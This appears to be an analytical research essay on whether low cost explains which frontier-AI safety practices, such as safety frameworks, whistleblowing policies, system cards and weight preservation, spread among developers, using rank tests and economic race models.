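Adoption then stalled, and METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that made the Seoul promise but hadn't kept it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. (IBM and Samsung published related documents that METR doesn't count.) The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found in July that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not made the Seoul promise. There has been no public sign of a thirteenth framework since.

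All twelve publishers had signed the Seoul commitments, so low cost can't be the only reason the documents spread. Governments had asked for them, and a signatory that didn't publish broke a public promise.

Companies also adopted the format of a safety framework more widely than its substance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. METR's two comparisons show slight improvement during 2025, when the number of frameworks with conditions for halting a launch rose from eight to nine. But by July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

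New frameworks from large developers are no longer evidence that the practice is spreading voluntarily. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies to publish a framework if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue, according to METR (2026). The EU code of practice is less strict about publication. Signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Mistral, which signed the code, could therefore comply with it without publishing anything.

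### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report misconduct or danger and how the company will protect them from retaliation. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish one, in October 2024. It did so after a row over agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

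Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a whistleblowing policy that covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The praise from AIWI, which campaigns for these policies, is a little generous because SB 53's protections for AI whistleblowers took effect two weeks later. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy, which The Information described as one-upping Anthropic.

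None of the other seven developers in the July 2026 index had published a full policy. Google and Meta have already paid to draft policies, which they described in answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute rated the quality of Google's policy 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. It rated Meta's 4.7.

Publishing whistleblowing policies is still voluntary. SB 53 requires companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to notify the relevant employees of their rights, but not to publish their policies. The EU code mentions publication only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk.

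### System cards on release day

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and by 2025 leading developers typically published one for each frontier model, though fairly often after the model's release date.

| Model | Released | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks late |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Six pages, three weeks late |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None, because OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
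| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None; the card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking |

Google said it had tested Gemini before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune (2025). xAI said it had run internal tests on Grok 4 but gave no details (Fortune (2025)). If both statements are true, the companies had already paid for the tests and only failed to write them up in time. Some published model cards were thin. Fortune reported that experts criticized Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's.

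SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they launch a new or substantially updated frontier model. A 2026 forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, pointed out this omission in the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, though its writers thought the model highly unlikely to enable a catastrophe. Whether the law requires a separate report for a variant like this depends on what counts as a substantial update.

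### Results of outside evaluations

Outsiders have published test results since at least March 2023, but developers still control much of what the public sees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers can publish freely about a model once it is on the market, but need approval to publish results from before the launch. OpenAI also has the final say over which of their findings go into its system cards, and some findings stay internal.

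Google DeepMind and Meta named their outside testers in the same survey, and both had used Apollo Research. Naming a tester is much less informative than publishing its results, and it is unclear how often either company lets testers publish. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any outside tests.

SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in an assessment, but not what they found. Starting in January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring an annual independent audit and publication of a redacted report. The auditors will check whether a developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

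### The weights of retired models

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models it used heavily internally, for as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes the terms in *On model weight preservation*. Retiring a model can upset users and limit research, and Anthropic also worries about safety and the models' possible welfare. The company interviews each retiring model about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

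Anthropic called its promise to preserve model weights "a small and low-cost first step". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, assumed the company was already keeping them. There is no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI has made a similar promise, but they may be keeping their old weights without saying so. Meta's downloadable models will survive on other people's computers whatever Meta does.

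### What the disclosures cost in cash

These estimates assume a full cost of $1 million per employee per year and leave out the cost of running tests. The storage estimate uses a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month.

| Disclosure | Work or storage assumed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Five people for three months | $1.25 million |
| System card | Ten people for two weeks | $385,000 per model |
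| Publishing an existing whistleblowing policy | Two people for two weeks | $77,000 |
| Clearing an outside evaluation for publication | Three people for one week | $58,000 per report |
| Keeping 20 retired models | Three copies of each, at 2 terabytes per copy | $33,000 a year |

Revisions add to the cost of a framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework. If each of the eight revisions took a fifth of the original work, the revisions cost $2 million in total, which is still tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Keeping a retired model available to customers would be much more expensive than storing it, because the company would have to reserve chips for it.

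If cash cost decided adoption, promises to keep old weights would have spread first and safety frameworks last. The opposite happened.

### Are they really cheap?

A company's lawyers might say that the work of drafting a promise matters less than the risks of publishing it. A published promise can lead to fines and lawsuits, expose secrets, or give critics something to quote when the company falls short.

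Fines are the easiest cost to estimate. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Ten violations in a year would cost at most $10 million, which is about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, or 2% of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Lawsuits could cost far more, especially for a listed company, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

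Developers can also limit their legal risk through careful wording. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps it separate from its SB 53 framework. The separation may reduce the legal risk of Anthropic's more ambitious promises, though misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still break the law.

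It is harder to put a dollar figure on embarrassment. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the late Gemini card, because Google had promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models (Fortune, 2025). A year later, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) used Altman's words against OpenAI. He had called employee-like access for outside evaluators "a great idea", and within weeks OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including one who had been a contact for an evaluator. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch founded AIWI and is hardly neutral, but the example shows that an executive's passing remark can expose a company to criticism as much as a formal policy can.

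Failing to publish can also embarrass a company. xAI got bad publicity for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades partly because they hadn't published safety frameworks. For some companies, publishing may reduce criticism overall.

The largest hidden cost of a system card is probably delay. If each week of delay forgoes $100 million in profit, as assumed for Anthropic's training delay, holding a launch for two weeks to finish a card would cost $200 million, about 500 times the cost of writing it. A developer can avoid most of this cost by starting the card earlier or assigning more people to it. But if the card isn't ready when the launch date is close, publishing it after the launch is much cheaper than delaying the launch.

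### Avoiding a circular argument

Evidence that a practice has a hidden cost must not depend on whether companies adopted it. For example, one could argue that Google would have published its whistleblowing policy if publication were low-cost, so publication must be costly. But Google's refusal couldn't then also be used as evidence that costly practices don't spread. By that reasoning, every low-cost practice that rivals ignored would be reclassified as costly, and no case could count against the hypothesis that cost predicts adoption.

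Some evidence suggests that AI companies are reluctant to publish their whistleblowing policies. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies that published their policies, so if their lobbying reflects a fear of disclosure, that fear didn't stop them from publishing.

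The Future of Life Institute asked developers with private whistleblowing policies why they kept them private. Meta replied that its policy was comprehensive, available to staff and summarized in its code of conduct, but didn't say why it was private. In the institute's earlier survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI acknowledged having a private policy but gave no reason.

SB 53 offers a better test, because it increased developers' legal exposure for the promises in their frameworks without making the frameworks harder to write. If legal exposure matters, developers should have cut back their promises around January 2026, when the law took effect. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the following month, but cited competition as the reason. METR's December 2025 comparison, published after California had passed the law, found slightly more frameworks with conditions for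 halting a launch than in March, the opposite of what legal exposure would predict. To measure the effect properly, someone could compare successive versions of each company's framework and check whether the company weakened the promises that SB 53 made enforceable more than its other promises.

There is no comparable evidence that keeping old weights has a hidden cost. Rivals may see little benefit in promising to keep theirs, or may already keep them and not care whether anyone knows. Unless evidence of a cost emerges, the promise should count as a low-cost practice that rivals ignored. Publishing a whistleblowing policy should count as one too, although the evidence there is less clear.

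## Does cost predict adoption?

Cost alone is a poor predictor of which practices rivals adopt. Rivals ignored the two cheapest practices and partly copied some of the most expensive. There may still be a cost above which rivals won't fully copy a practice, since none is known to have fully copied one that cost the first developer $100 million a year or more.

### The ten cases together

The table below shows gross costs to the first developer to adopt each practice, which is Anthropic unless the table names another. Low-cost disclosures have three rows because rivals treated them so differently. The dollar figures for classifiers assume a developer that spends $10 billion a year serving customers.

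| Practice | Estimated cost | Quality of the estimate | Rivals that adopted it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising to keep retired models' weights | $33,000 a year | Fair | None known |
| Publishing a whistleblowing policy (OpenAI) | $77,000 | Fair, but leaves out legal risk | None; Anthropic followed in part after 14 months |
| Publishing a safety framework | $1.25 million | Fair | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
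| Embedding outside evaluators | Under $3 million a year | Fair, but leaves out leaked secrets | OpenAI, in part |
| Misuse classifiers | $2.4 billion a year at the early 2025 overhead, $100 million at the 2026 one | Good for computing, poor for dollars | Google, in part |
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | $100–300 million a year | Fair; rests on the company's word | None |
| Keeping all customers' data for 30 days | $60–460 million in one quarter | Poor | None |
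| Withholding a finished model | $180–775 million | Poor | OpenAI, in part |
| Strict biology and cyber filters | Unknown | No estimate | Unclear; OpenAI built similar limits itself |
| Limits on military use | $150 million a year in Pentagon sales, possibly far more from the government's reaction | Fair for the sales, poor for the rest | Unknown |
| Delaying a training run | $3 million to $2.7 billion | Poor | Too early to tell |
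| Protecting model weights | Up to $260 million a year in staff | Poor | Unknown |

The first eight rows have both a rough cost and a known outcome so far. To test the hypothesis, we rank these practices by the middle of each cost range and give each one 2 points if a rival adopted it fully, 1 if a rival adopted it in part and 0 if none did. Eight practices make 28 pairs. A pair supports the hypothesis if the cheaper practice has more points, and counts against it if the more expensive one does. For example, safety frameworks are cheaper than the ban on Chinese-owned customers and have more points, so that pair supports the hypothesis.

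| Version of the test | Pairs for | Pairs against | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, with classifiers at their 2026 cost | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Classifiers at their early 2025 cost | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra not counted as adoption | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| If one rival had promised to keep its old weights | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Both ignored disclosures left out | 9 | 2 | 4 |

The main version is close to a tie, and the result is very sensitive to small changes. If one rival had made a promise that costs about $33,000 a year, the count would have been 15 to 6 in favor of the hypothesis.

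Cost looks like a good predictor if both ignored disclosures are left out, but there is no fair reason to leave them out, and even then the result could easily be luck. Of the six remaining practices, one scores 2, three score 1 and two score 0. Those scores can be distributed over six cost ranks in 60 ways, and 7 of them have two or fewer pairs that contradict the hypothesis, so chance alone would do at least this well about 12% of the time.

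More cases would help only if they were chosen differently. These are practices with some public information about them, and Anthropic has the most reason to publicize the costs it wants credit for. A rival that tightened its security without announcing it wouldn't appear. The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI or Google made every adoption in the table, so the test is close to a record of how two companies responded to Anthropic. Three of the eight practices (embedded evaluators, data retention and withholding a model) are less than a year old, so rivals still have time to adopt them.

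This sample is small, but it is enough to refute the rule that rivals always adopt cheap practices. If they did, several would have promised by now to keep old model weights. The sample is too small to show how much a given increase in cost reduces the chance of adoption, or to separate the effect of cost from that of the other differences between a $1 million document and a $300 million refusal to sell.

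### Exceptions in both directions

Besides the two disclosures they ignored, developers have passed over other cheap practices. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and calculated that a company matching the best peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Every commitment needed for that score is already in at least one competitor's written framework.

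The gap between the median company and the best practices among its peers is widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The best governance practices would earn 75%, but the median company scored 20%, about a quarter of that. In risk analysis, which may require new science, the median company reached 44% of the best level (17 out of 39). If low cost drove adoption, the gap should be smaller in governance, because companies can borrow those practices from banks and airlines. Yet most frameworks don't describe a senior executive in charge of risk, who might cost $2 million a year, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. However, a risk executive with real authority can also stop a launch, which costs far more than a salary, and a company may have such an executive without mentioning it in its framework.

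*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers, also describes many recent incidents as preventable with existing methods and calls for stronger incentives to use those methods.

Costly practices do spread, but mostly when several companies run into the same danger. OpenAI was spending as much as 16% of its computing on safety reasoning in some launches before Anthropic published a low-cost way to filter requests. OpenAI later slowed the launch of Astra. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said a breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI probably wasn't copying Anthropic in any of these cases.

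### What theory predicts

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simple framework in which a developer can make a model safer by making it less useful, but will give up only so much usefulness. People who want more safety can invent methods that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or they can persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

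The model assumes that developers choose safeguards by cost-efficiency rather than lowest cost. Suppose a developer will give up at most 4% of an AI model's usefulness. One safeguard reduces usefulness by 1% and risk by 2 points, while another reduces usefulness by 4% and risk by 20 points. The developer should choose the second, because it removes 5 points of risk for each 1% of usefulness lost, compared with 2 points for the first. A promise to keep old weights costs almost nothing, but it may have failed to spread because rivals think it does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

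The Redwood author thinks the model works well for a developer that takes the risks seriously but has to hurry because a less careful competitor is close behind. It can also work when employees bargain with the company, for instance by threatening to quit, because they know the work and can ask for whatever reduces risk most at a given cost.

Cost is a poor predictor of adoption when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, poorly informed staff or the public. The author thinks these cases are plausibly the more important ones. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, which may not be the same as reducing risk. Cost still matters, but so does whether outsiders can understand a demand, whether an influential group likes it and whether anyone can verify that the company complied. Safety frameworks fit this account, because governments could ask for a document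 and then check whether it existed. Published whistleblowing policies fit less well, because most developers haven't published one, even though campaigners have asked for them and they are just as easy to check.

A more mathematical model, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, puts the competition itself at the center. Several developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

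performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

chance of winning = own performance ÷ everyone's performance combined

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing. The most important number is θ. When θ is high, better performance makes a system much harder to make safe, so the safety tax is large. "Safety" is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 4 to 1 mean the developer has an 80% chance of avoiding one.

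Suppose two identical developers each have 100 units of computing and spend 80 on performance, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1. If one of them moves 8 units to safety, its performance falls by about 5%, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 48.7%. Its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to about 83%. If winning is worth $100 billion, the move costs it about $1.3 billion in expected winnings. Its rival gets the same protection without moving any units, because a disaster hurts everyone. If both developers move 8 units, each still has a 50% chance of winning.

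The model therefore predicts that developers will hesitate to adopt costly practices alone, and that the closest races will be among the least safe. quevivasbien explains that safety can be especially low when one developer has a small lead, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to what their opponent had just done. But real companies don't always behave this way. OpenAI slowed Astra while it was well behind Anthropic in revenue.

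In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose once and at the same time, so none can copy a practice after seeing a rival adopt it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows two firms to change speed at any moment. If the firms are level and their models are not too far ahead of safety research, both can pause without a government requiring it. If their models are further ahead than that, they race. But racing remains a stable outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the models can. Two firms with the same costs may therefore pause or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

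*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the number of competing firms exceeds a critical threshold, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

A ranking in dollars also doesn't show who bears the cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking chips for safety work from customers with taking them from research on more capable models. Slowing research delays both better models and the day when the research chips can serve customers. In the baseline calculation, customers lose less if the chips come from them, provided they would receive more than 63.5% of the computing once that research ends. But when research already uses more than about 64% of the chips, customers lose less if research is slowed, and Gan cites one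 developer's accounts in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan measures what customers lose, though, and a developer worried about its lead may still prefer to take the chips from them.

### Recruits, customers, scares and laws

Amodei attributes the spread of safety practices to a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to match it. This pressure comes mainly through recruits, whom Amodei asks to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few people. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

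Recruitment could make a cheap practice profitable. If a safety framework costs about $1 million and attracts ten researchers who are each worth $2 million a year more than they cost, the developer gains $20 million a year from them. That is only a tenth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic may lose by refusing Chinese-owned customers. Recruitment should therefore lead more developers to adopt cheap practices but have little effect on adoption of the most expensive ones.

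Whistleblowing policies are a good test of how much recruits influence which practices spread, because employees benefit from these policies directly. If recruits had much influence, the policies should have been among the first practices to spread, but no rival published one within a year of OpenAI publishing its own. Candidates may care about the protection and not whether the policy is public, since Google's private policy is about as good as the published ones. Amodei also names no practice that spread through recruits' influence, and a rival can be "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it.

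He adds that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead. The evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Anthropic's most widely copied practice, the safety framework, dates from 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. None of the practices it has started since passing OpenAI in business customers has spread as far, although they are newer and mostly more expensive.

Safety can also help sell a product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. Where only safe products sell, the safety tax shrinks or disappears. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how strong this incentive is when a developer sells a model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, so agencies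 will pay for a safer model. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

The developer may still invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost $6 million and save ten travel agencies $1 million each. If the developer can charge them only half of what they save, it gets $5 million and doesn't do the training. Tsoy's analysis also covers only everyday errors. A travel agency loses no bookings if the model it uses could also help someone make a pathogen, so customers have little reason to pay for the safeguards that matter most in the table.

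Customers notice some safety practices mainly as a nuisance. They could see Anthropic's data retention rule and its refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies, and in both cases OpenAI could win business by not doing the same. Visibility therefore helps a practice spread only if customers like the practice.

Shared alarm about a specific danger explains the adoption of expensive practices better than cost does. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models despite the expense once their own tests showed a danger in biology or hacking. This explanation also fits some of the cheap practices that failed to spread, because alarm gives developers no reason to adopt a practice unconnected to any particular danger, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy.

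Government pressure can override cost. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials restricted GPT-5.6 because they thought its abilities resembled those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. Law explains less about the first safety frameworks. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months of Anthropic's, long before California required one. Anthropic claims credit for this, and the dates are at least consistent with its account. Developers that published frameworks later had all made a promise to governments in Seoul, so government pressure probably mattered more for them.

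### The White House commitments

Another test uses a larger set of practices, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

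The companies did worst on protecting model weights, as they would if cost mattered, but several of their other low scores are for cheap actions. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting weights, and the average was 17%. (One passage gives 22.9%, but the individual scores described in the paper are consistent with 17%.)

| Commitment or action | Likely cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | Low | 16 of 16 companies |
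| Marking AI-made images and audio | Moderate | 84% average among the eight companies that make them |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Low | 34% average |
| Protecting model weights | High | 17% average |
| Sharing information with governments | Low | 2 of 16 companies |
| Helping citizens understand AI | Low | 0 of 16 companies |

The cost column is a rough judgment, but no reasonable estimates would make these results follow cost. Anthropic's public contest for breaking its filters paid out only $55,000 in prizes, yet half of the companies showed no evidence of any reward program for flaws in AI systems. Every company described what its models can do, which also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues attribute this universal disclosure to market forces.

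The low score for weight security is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published. Some of the sixteen companies also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

Larger and richer companies scored better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. The gap may exist because money makes safety practices easier to adopt, because these companies face more scrutiny, or because their staff have more to publish.

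### When adoption lowers the cost

If adopted practices do tend to cost less, that may be because developers make them cheaper after adopting them. Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest example. Anthropic built an expensive version first, and then had a strong reason to make it cheaper because its safety policy required classifiers. It calls that policy an "internal forcing function" and credits it with pushing the company to develop increasingly accurate classifiers.

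Adopting a safeguard can lower its cost, so costs measured afterward can mislead about why developers adopted it. For example, two safeguards might each cost $1 billion a year at first. Developers adopt one because of a scare, and their engineers reduce its cost to $100 million. Nobody adopts the other, so nobody improves it. An observer comparing their costs two years later could wrongly conclude that cost determined adoption, even though both safeguards cost the same when developers chose.

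Measuring cost at the time of the decision avoids this problem, so the date of the classifier estimate matters in the rank test. At their early cost, classifiers rank as the most expensive practice, and the result moves from 9–10 to 7–12 against the hypothesis. Google's decision is harder to date. It researched its own probes during 2025, after Anthropic had shown that probes could run at low cost but before Anthropic published its 1% system.

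Adopting a practice can also lower its cost, even if it first looked too expensive to keep. Anthropic's biology filter became far more precise within two months of launch, and the company's data retention rule led to a design that more customers could accept. Cost estimates from a practice's first weeks therefore overstate what it would cost a rival that waits to adopt it. This doesn't apply to costs that engineers can do little to reduce, such as revenue lost by refusing a customer.

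### Promises developers can afford

After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, many people expected the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, published in June by an engineer who had recommended Anthropic to others, argues more generally that a company growing this fast will abandon any commitment that becomes a disadvantage, however sincere the people who made it. The engineer also thinks a pledge to slow down only if every rival verifiably does the same will never have to be kept, because one of them will always refuse.

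The history of safety frameworks supports this view. Rivals copied the document, which was cheap, but the four largest publishers of frameworks later weakened or dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, which was the potentially expensive part. GovAI had worried that others would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It isn't clear that they did, since competition gave each company the same reason to weaken them.

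Anthropic's other decisions fit less well. It published the revised policy on February 24, the same day Hegseth gave it three days to drop its limits on military use. Two days later it refused, risking far more than the Pentagon contract. In one week, the company gave up one potentially very expensive promise and kept another. In November it also delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, though this was a much smaller sacrifice than the old commitment could have required.

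There is also no obvious cost at which a promise becomes too expensive to keep. Anthropic has kept its ban on Chinese-owned customers, which cost it perhaps 2% to 5% of revenue when it began. It relaxed the data retention rule after twelve weeks, when the rule was costing perhaps 0.4% to 2.7% of that quarter's revenue. These estimates are rough, and the retention rule could have cost the larger share. The rules also differed in ways unrelated to cost. Anthropic could replace the retention rule with something that served much the same purpose and that its largest customers would accept, but no technical fix would let it sell to a company it had decided not to serve.

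A fair version of the theory must specify in advance a price at which Anthropic will give up a practice. If we instead assume that Anthropic could afford whatever it kept, the theory is true by definition, just as it would be if we called a practice costly only because rivals ignored it. The open-ended hold on new models may provide a test, because outsiders may be able to see how many weeks of postponed sales the company accepts.
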